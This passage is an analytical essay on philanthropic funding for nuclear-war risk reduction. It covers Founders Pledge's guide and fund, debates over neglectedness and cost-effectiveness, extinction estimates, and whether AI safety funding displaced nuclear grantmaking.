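Ruhl offers eight possible reasons why funders avoid right-of-boom work, some of them political. Acton told him that people on the left do not want to admit that anyone could control a nuclear war, because doing so might justify new low-yield weapons. People on the right, Acton said, fear looking like Dr. Strangelove. Funders may also think a nuclear war would be impossible to contain. Ruhl replies that no one has tested this, and that the world should prepare for prevention to fail.

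More troublingly, the work could be dangerous, because leaders may be more willing to risk a limited nuclear war if they believe they can win or survive it.

Ruhl replies that nuclear war could also start by accident or through unintended escalation, and that the world needs some insurance against this. He also suggests that civil defence could discourage an attack by making its results less certain. Grilo disagrees, citing the social scientist Chris Blattman, who lists uncertainty among five main causes of war. Ruhl accepts that the overall concern is valid and wants donors to fund research on it.

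His argument about accidents shows that the work could be useful, but not that the benefit outweighs the danger. Planning that made the average nuclear war 10% less deadly would still do more harm than good if it raised the chance of war by more than about 11%, for example from 1% a year to 1.12%. Nobody can detect a change that small. Donors could lower the danger by choosing projects that give leaders little reason for confidence, such as communication links or food research.

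### The break-even calculation

In Appendix 2, Ruhl asks whether nuclear grants could compete with the best global health charities. He extends Shulman and Thornley's argument in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without giving special weight to the far future.

Ruhl assumes a world of 9 billion people and considers two kinds of catastrophe, one that kills 10% of people (900 million) and one that kills 95% (8.55 billion). He takes their probabilities from Metaculus, a forecasting website. He puts private nuclear funding in 2021 at $32.1 million, so doubling it would cost another $32.1 million a year. He guesses that this would cut the risk by 1% of its current level. He then calculates how large the cut must be for the money to do as much good as cash gifts to the world's poorest people.

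Another of his benchmarks, the Against Malaria Foundation, makes the logic easier to follow. It provides bed nets and saves a life for about $3,845, so $32.1 million would save about 8,350 lives. In May 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance that a nuclear catastrophe, if it happened, would kill at least 95% of people. Assuming 8.55 billion deaths in that case and 900 million otherwise, the average death toll is about 1.28 billion. The table applies this to three illustrative probabilities.

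| Yearly chance of a nuclear catastrophe | Expected deaths per year | Cut in risk needed to match bed nets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6.4 million | 0.13% |
| 0.1% | 1.28 million | 0.65% |
| 0.01% | 128,000 | 6.5% |

If Ruhl's guess of a 1% cut is right, nuclear grants do better than bed nets in the first two cases and much worse in the third. He has no data behind this guess, and he writes that the entire calculation depends on it. The calculation also assumes that extra spending reduces the risk at all, though he argues elsewhere in the guide that even well-meant measures might increase it. It is most useful for showing donors what they would have to believe to choose nuclear grants over bed nets.

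### The outside reviews

Founders Pledge published two favourable outside reviews with the guide. James Scouras, a physicist at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and a former Pentagon scientist, agreed that the United States and its allies had relied too heavily on deterrence. He wanted more work on stopping small nuclear wars from growing and on recovering from wars of any size. Ruhl had drawn heavily on Scouras's research, so they were likely to agree.

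Matthew Gentzel praised the guide's breadth and its treatment of uncertainty. He also thought people with rare expertise could still make progress on preventing nuclear use, even though that work gets more attention, and suggested training more such people. Gentzel co-leads Longview's nuclear grantmaking, which seeks donors for the same field, and he had contributed several points to the guide. Grilo's comments challenge the argument more than either review does.

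### The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund

Founders Pledge had also launched a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which Ruhl managed. It pays for work on AI, biological and nuclear dangers, with a focus on great-power relations. An early $200,000 grant allowed Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute, to resume a US–China dialogue on nuclear strategy after its funding ran short, according to Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*.

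The fund grew quickly in 2025. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* gives $8.25 million in contributions, $1.68 million in grants and a balance of $7.46 million on 3 December. Three of its ten grants that year were mainly nuclear:

- $400,000 for research on how to end a nuclear war
- $250,000 to Pacific Forum for a new dialogue between American, Russian and Chinese experts
- about $40,000 to Inter Mediate, through the Consortium

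These add up to about $690,000, or 41% of the money granted. Another $100,000 went towards teaching arms control negotiators about AI, and including it would raise the share to 47%. By either count, the fund's nuclear giving was about a twentieth of the $15 million a year that MacArthur used to provide.

The fund ended the year with more than four times what it had granted, so money was not the main limit. Much of the money had arrived late in the year, and Founders Pledge planned to spend most of it over the following quarters. It is unclear how much will go to nuclear work, because seven of the ten grants in 2025 were mainly about AI.

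Even so, a modest nuclear grant can matter in a small field. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* estimates that philanthropists spend a total of $1 million to $4 million a year on unofficial diplomacy involving the United States. The new Pacific Forum grant equals 6% to 25% of that total.

The war-termination project came most directly from Ruhl's research. Founders Pledge developed it with Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, who had reviewed an earlier version of Ruhl's right-of-boom analysis. Kori Schake leads the work at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. This fits Ruhl's advice to fund conservative institutions as well, so that the research is more likely to reach Republican administrations.

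The one-year project covers communication during a nuclear war, changes to command and control, how AI might affect negotiations, and "dead hand" systems, which could launch a retaliatory strike even after an attack had killed a country's leaders. According to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, the participants are also studying how enemies could negotiate peace after nuclear attacks on civilians. Founders Pledge's published accounts do not yet report any effect on policy.

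Ruhl's top recommendation in 2023 was a larger research programme on deterrence between the United States, Russia and China. He thought $250,000 to $500,000 a year would pay for a good project at one institution, but $1 million to $10 million a year could transform the field. The fund's 2025 grants were closer to the smaller of these two options.

Ruhl has since left. The 2025 report calls him co-lead of the fund for 2025 and part of 2026, but Coefficient Giving's staff profile *Christian Ruhl* dates his move to its biosecurity team to June 2025. In January 2026 Founders Pledge introduced Libbie Prescott, a molecular biologist and former US diplomat, as the new head of its work on catastrophic risks (*Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott*). By September its website no longer included Prescott on the team and listed Matt Lerner, who had led its research team since 2021, as head of the programme that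 runs the fund.

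## Did effective altruists undervalue nuclear work?

Before MacArthur's grants ran out, effective altruists were already arguing about whether they undervalued nuclear work. Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, *Why aren't EA funders funding the NTI?* (Young, 2022) asked on the movement's online forum why its donors had not stepped in to fund the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a large American security nonprofit that MacArthur had supported. *Are we already past the precipice* found almost nothing on nuclear deterrence among Open Philanthropy's grants and called this "an obvious blind spot".

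Benjamin Todd made a more careful case in a May 2024 appeal. He put private funding for nuclear security at $30 million a year, less than a third of the budget of the film *Oppenheimer*. Causes that effective altruists also call neglected, such as AI safety, biosecurity and farm animal welfare, were receiving hundreds of millions. The danger also seemed to be growing. There were credible reports that Russia had considered using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine in autumn 2022, and China was on track to triple its arsenal.

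But Todd was unsure that nuclear work was a better use of money than AI safety or biosecurity, and he did not think Open Philanthropy was obviously wrong to fund those instead. He was appealing to smaller donors, especially those who doubt the arguments about AI. In Young's discussion two years earlier, he had guessed that a donation to NTI did 1% to 10% as much good as one to the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports work on AI risk, but more good than one to about 99% of charities.

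### What governments already spend

Todd counted only donations, but Vasco Grilo, who had challenged Ruhl's guide, wanted to include government spending as well. 80,000 Hours then estimated that the world spent $1 billion to $10 billion a year on preventing nuclear war, after discounting spending that did little to reduce the risk. Grilo treated these figures as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. The mean of this distribution is $4.04 billion. Private funding totals $47 million a year, or 1.16% of that mean, and MacArthur's $15 million is about 0.4%.

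The effect of MacArthur's exit on the value of an extra dollar depends heavily on whether government spending is included in the total. Suppose that value is inversely proportional to the money already being spent. If private donors fund work that governments don't, the exit cut the total from $47 million to $32 million and made the next dollar 47% more valuable. If government money funds the same work, the next dollar became only 0.4% more valuable.

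Ruhl thought 80,000 Hours' spending range, which was in the billions of dollars, was misleading. He guessed that it included reactor safety and some of the upkeep of nuclear arsenals. Grilo replied that 80,000 Hours meant the range to cover only the prevention of nuclear war, and that securing bomb material does help prevent nuclear war. Grilo was probably right about the arsenals, since governments spent $82.9 billion on nuclear weapons in 2022 and the range is far too low to include most of that.

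Still, the range was a guess, and 80,000 Hours has since lowered it. In *Nuclear weapons*, the organisation now suggests that governments spend around $10 billion on reducing nuclear risk, mainly to counter terrorism and proliferation. It counts this as $1 billion because so little of the money goes towards preventing the largest wars. Using the $1 billion figure, private funding before MacArthur left was 4.7% of the total, four times Grilo's share.

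The estimate of private funding is also uncertain. An earlier version of the same profile put philanthropic spending in 2021 at $57 million to $190 million, well above the totals from the Peace and Security Funding Index. Counts of foundation grants can miss organisations that raise their money elsewhere. NTI spent $19.5 million in 2022 and had net assets of $79 million, which led one forum member to doubt that the field was in dire need.

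A better defence of Todd's claim is that governments will not pay for some kinds of work. Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* cites Gary Samore of Harvard's Belfer Center, who said that the US government spent very little on developing nuclear policy or on education about it. Governments have even less reason to fund criticism of their own plans. Toma argues that somebody outside government has to act as a check, because governments pursue narrow national interests while a nuclear war would affect everyone.

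She compared the $42 million she expected from private donors with the $63.4 billion a year that the United States spent on its nuclear forces. By 2025 American spending had reached $69.2 billion, out of $119 billion worldwide, according to figures from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons reported by Common Dreams. This money mostly buys and maintains weapons, so it is a poor measure of spending to make them less dangerous, but it shows how much government activity a successful policy grant could influence.

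Grilo expected governments to pay for the most valuable work themselves, before diminishing returns set in. That expectation is reasonable for guarding uranium, but not for advocacy against a weapons programme. Independent policy work is therefore neglected even after counting government budgets, while the security of nuclear material is much less neglected.

### Can more money change anything?

SoGive, a charity evaluator, asked experts whether donors should replace MacArthur's money. Most liked the idea, though several worked for organisations that depended on such donations. A minority thought MacArthur had arguably left for good reason, after spending heavily for too little impact. They thought some "creative destruction" might help by making room for new approaches, even if the field lost momentum and talented people. SoGive did not try to find out whether MacArthur agreed. It also found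 no widely accepted theory of how to reduce nuclear risk, and some organisations' approaches seemed to contradict each other.

Ruhl answered that only the Big Bet had failed. According to a comment in Young's discussion, Joan Rohlfing, NTI's president, also attributed MacArthur's exit to new leaders who cared more about climate change and social justice. But even if MacArthur left for other reasons, that does not prove its grants worked. Ruhl agreed that some disruption could be useful. Todd called tractability the main objection to his own appeal.

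Nuclear philanthropy has had some large successes. Open Philanthropy credits the Nunn–Lugar programme, which Carnegie and MacArthur grants had helped to bring about, with dismantling 7,514 warheads, about 15% of the American and Soviet stockpiles in 1991. Istra Fuhrmann and Alexandra Toma give two more examples in *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever-Present Danger* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2022). Ploughshares Fund helped organise the campaign for the Senate to ratify New START, which cut deployed strategic warheads by roughly 30%. Carnegie funded Princeton researchers to work out how Iran could redesign its Arak reactor so that it could not produce weapons-grade material, which removed a technical obstacle to the 2015 nuclear deal.

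Fuhrmann and Toma both worked for the funders' network and were trying to attract donors, so they chose successes. Neither agreement lasted, but New START limited the two largest arsenals for fifteen years, which would be a very good return on a campaign if the Senate would not have approved the treaty without it. Public pressure has failed in other cases. Most Americans supported the treaty to ban nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it.

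Success is also hard to recognise. James McKeon, a programme officer at Carnegie, told Axios that every day without a nuclear attack could count as a success, but that Carnegie wanted to be more specific. Some grants could do harm. 80,000 Hours warns that persuading a country to stop threatening nuclear retaliation might encourage its enemies to start a conventional war.

The record suggests that private money occasionally contributes to very large results when governments are willing to act, but it gives no reliable estimate of what an average grant achieves. The disappointing final years of MacArthur's nuclear grantmaking are a reason to expect less from similar grants now, especially while the great powers are barely negotiating, but they cannot show that the whole field is hopeless.

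### How much nuclear war matters to the long-term future

In 2023, after *Oppenheimer* came out, a forum member asked why effective altruists gave nuclear security so much less attention than AI or biosecurity. Some replied that strong norms had prevented nuclear attacks since 1945, that experts saw little chance of more than marginal improvements, or that the movement had few contacts among the people who run nuclear forces. Another common answer was that a nuclear war would almost certainly leave survivors. That argument matters most to longtermists, who give special weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

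Grilo tried to calculate the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war between 2025 and 2050. He multiplied three numbers:

- a 1.31% yearly chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, from Metaculus forecasts
- a 4.22% chance that the war then leaves the world without enough food
- a one-in-a-million chance that the food shortage causes extinction

For the second number, he ran a simulation that varied how many weapons exploded, how many hit cities and how much soot they produced. He assumed food would run short if more than about 84 million tonnes of soot reached the upper atmosphere. For the third, he used the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years.

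The product is about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Grilo then took the geometric mean of this and a far lower estimate, 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, based on deaths in past wars. His final figure was 5.9 × 10⁻¹², or about 1 in 170 billion a year. He concluded that others had greatly overestimated the risk. 80,000 Hours lists his estimate alongside many others, some of which are for extinction and some for any existential catastrophe:

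| Source | What it covers | Chance from 2024 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| David Denkenberger, 2018 | Existential catastrophe | 20% |
| Nuclear experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.55% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 0.08% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.07% |
| Vasco Grilo, 2024 | Extinction | 0.00000005% |

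The superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a yearly risk about 600,000 times as high as Grilo's.

The weakest number in Grilo's calculation is the one in a million. A critic pointed out that the average lifespan of mammal species can't tell us how likely a species is to survive when it has just run out of food. Grilo answered that humans are so much more capable than other mammals that only a famine would put them in a comparable position. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who has modelled nuclear winter, guessed that the chance of extinction was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 for a war with nearly twice as much soot. Even with his higher figure, Grilo's multiplication would give an extinction risk of only about 1 in 18 million a year.

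A more general objection is that the whole model could be wrong. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the true yearly risk is at least 1 in 100,000, their estimate should be at least 1 in a million, however low the risk is otherwise. That is about 170,000 times Grilo's result. Grilo accepted this way of averaging, but still expected his estimate to stay extremely low. His exact figure deserves little confidence, but his broader conclusion that nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone has much wider support, including from several of his critics.

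Grilo guessed that AI has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction each year, which is 1.69 million times his estimate of the risk from nuclear war. He also estimated that the world spent 35 times as much on nuclear risk as on AI safety, so AI carried nearly 60 million times as much extinction risk per dollar of existing spending. He expected the real advantage of AI grants to be far smaller, partly because nuclear war also has indirect effects. He later decided that expected deaths were a better measure for work meant to save lives, and was no longer sure that AI was the more pressing problem. This change of view weakens the use of his 60 million figure as an argument against nuclear grants.

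He does think some animal charities are much more cost-effective than either nuclear work or global health. He estimates that campaigns to improve the lives of farmed chickens are about 446 times as cost-effective as doubling nuclear security funding would be on Ruhl's figures. That comparison depends heavily on how much weight a donor gives to animal suffering.

### The indirect harm

One of Grilo's critics agreed that direct extinction was very unlikely but thought Grilo had missed most of the existential risk. The critic argued that a war that destroyed the United States, Russia and their allies could end international cooperation, release secret biological weapons, or leave a dictatorship in control of powerful AI and able to keep power permanently. In comments on Todd's *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024), Ord said he had assumed the collapse of civilisation was about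 ten times as likely as direct extinction, with a 90% chance of recovery. Including collapse therefore roughly doubled his estimates for several risks. He had left out other effects, such as how living on the brink of nuclear war might increase other dangers.

Grilo replied that people who worry about permanent dictatorship should work on that directly, probably through AI. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons problem profile*, however, argued that many AI disasters would cause extinction through something else, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, so donors should spread their money more widely.

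The indirect harm gives longtermists a reason to care about nuclear war even if it would leave many survivors, but it doesn't follow that they should move money from AI. The critic who raised this harm still thought extra donations would do more good against other risks, and 80,000 Hours guesses that the indirect effects are no more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than the direct ones. It estimates the total existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at about 1 in 10,000. But it puts the chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at around 1 in 10, and considers the problem pressing for that reason alone.

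### Preparing for the worst, or preventing the first strike

Denkenberger, whose estimate is the highest in the table, thinks food is the neglected part of the problem. He co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies foods that people could produce quickly in a nuclear winter. He agrees that AI safety should receive more money in total than nuclear risk. But he considers preparing for a loss of sunlight competitive with AI safety per dollar, because so few people work on it.

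He also doubts that a small group of survivors would easily rebuild civilisation. If only 1,000 to 10,000 people remained, he thinks the population might take 100,000 years to recover, long enough for several supervolcanic eruptions. Farming began when the climate was unusually stable, the Industrial Revolution happened only once, and survivors would have less fossil fuel and phosphorus. One forum member replied that so few people could live for decades on canned food from a single large city. Denkenberger expected survivors to have eaten those stores before their numbers fell so low.

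Grilo thinks distributing food would save more lives than finding new ways to produce it. He cites the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, which estimated that a pilot study of emergency food would be 14 times as cost-effective as leading global health charities, and lobbying for smaller arsenals 5,250 times as cost-effective. Grilo cut the lobbying figure to about 50 because he expected closer study to lower it, but he left the food figure unchanged. The two estimates then differ by less than a factor of four, which is small given how rough both are.

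Sarah Weiler rejects the focus on the worst wars altogether. In *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks* (2022), she argues that even one nuclear attack could have catastrophic consequences, by escalating or by making later attacks easier to contemplate. She thinks nobody can estimate how likely these consequences are or tell whether preparations made today would help. In her view, money spent on the worst cases leaves less for preventing any attack, and talk of "small-scale" nuclear war could weaken the taboo on using the weapons. She also worries that such language numbs people morally, but admits she could not turn this worry into a firm argument.

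Other forum members replied that deep uncertainty is a reason to fund several approaches, and that far more people already work on prevention than on preparation. Grilo, though, offered some support for Weiler's position. In the record of conventional wars, a war ten times as deadly is only about 0.25% as likely, so it contributes about 2.5% as much to expected deaths. The ratio would be different for nuclear wars, which can grow much faster. Still, a war's size alone cannot justify giving it priority, because its probability matters as much. Weiler is also right that preventing the first strike prevents every larger nuclear war, although donors already spend nearly all their money on that part of the problem.

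### Did AI displace nuclear work?

Open Philanthropy, which began as a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, considered nuclear weapons well before AI became its main concern. In October 2014 it named biosecurity and geoengineering as its leading candidates among catastrophic risks. It had reviewed nuclear policy and found that foundations were spending about $30 million a year on the field. It saw gaps in American advocacy and in policy work abroad, but thought a new American funder would struggle to support foreign programmes. It also doubted that more money could do much to reduce arsenals, partly because American and Russian stockpiles had been falling steadily without the extra money.

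In March 2015 Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity first, AI in a second group and nuclear weapons in a third. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* explains that risks fell below the priorities if they were very unlikely to disrupt civilisation or if there seemed to be less unfunded work worth doing. In the ranking, Open Philanthropy rated nuclear risk as medium-high but saw few suitable opportunities left. AI was not yet a clear favourite. Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to AI safety research, and Open Philanthropy was unsure how much room this left for other funders.

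By September, AI had moved to the top alongside biosecurity (GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015)). Open Philanthropy's *Global catastrophic risks* (2016) lists only those two as focus areas. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy's website also listed forecasting and building up the wider field, but no nuclear programme. So Open Philanthropy had already left nuclear weapons out of its top priorities before AI rose, and would have ranked biosecurity above them in any case.

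Open Philanthropy gave almost $6 million for research on nuclear winter in 2017 and 2020. Grilo counted $15.3 million of nuclear grants influenced by funders aligned with effective altruism up to early 2024. About four-fifths of that came from Open Philanthropy's nuclear winter grants, the Future of Life Institute's grants for research on nuclear war, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's support for ALLFED. These funders mainly supported research on the effects of a nuclear war and ways to feed survivors, whereas most of MacArthur's nuclear funding had gone to policy work.

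There is less evidence about the decisions after MacArthur left. Todd wrote that after FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy raised its bar for grants and concentrated on AI safety and biosecurity. In his 2024 update, he guessed that at least 60% of effective altruist resources for catastrophic risks went to AI. He also suggested that Open Philanthropy's limited staff made small grants in unfamiliar fields unattractive, because staff could spend the same time on larger grants elsewhere. Todd is a well-connected outsider, and his impressions make it plausible that AI crowded out a larger nuclear programme after 2022, but Open Philanthropy has not said that it would have started one otherwise.

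The reasons Open Philanthropy gave in 2015 are weaker now. Stockpiles ready for military use have been growing since about 2017, China more than doubled its arsenal between 2020 and 2024, and New START is no longer in force. Private funding is back to roughly $30 million a year, the level Open Philanthropy found in 2015, but that is worth considerably less after inflation. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still hosts the old review with a warning that some of it may be out of date. If effective altruists undervalued nuclear policy, the best evidence is that their largest funder's main published case against it rests on conditions that no longer hold.

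AI safety receives more private funding than nuclear security, but the difference is hard to measure. Using figures from around 2024, 80,000 Hours compares about $30 million a year of private nuclear funding with at least $50 million for preventing an AI catastrophe. Grilo counted $114 million for AI safety in 2023, but this included $32 million from AI companies and some government grants. Todd's figure of "hundreds of millions" is higher than both, and he did not break it down by cause. Depending on the count, AI safety received from less than twice to several times as much private money as nuclear security, before adding government spending on either.
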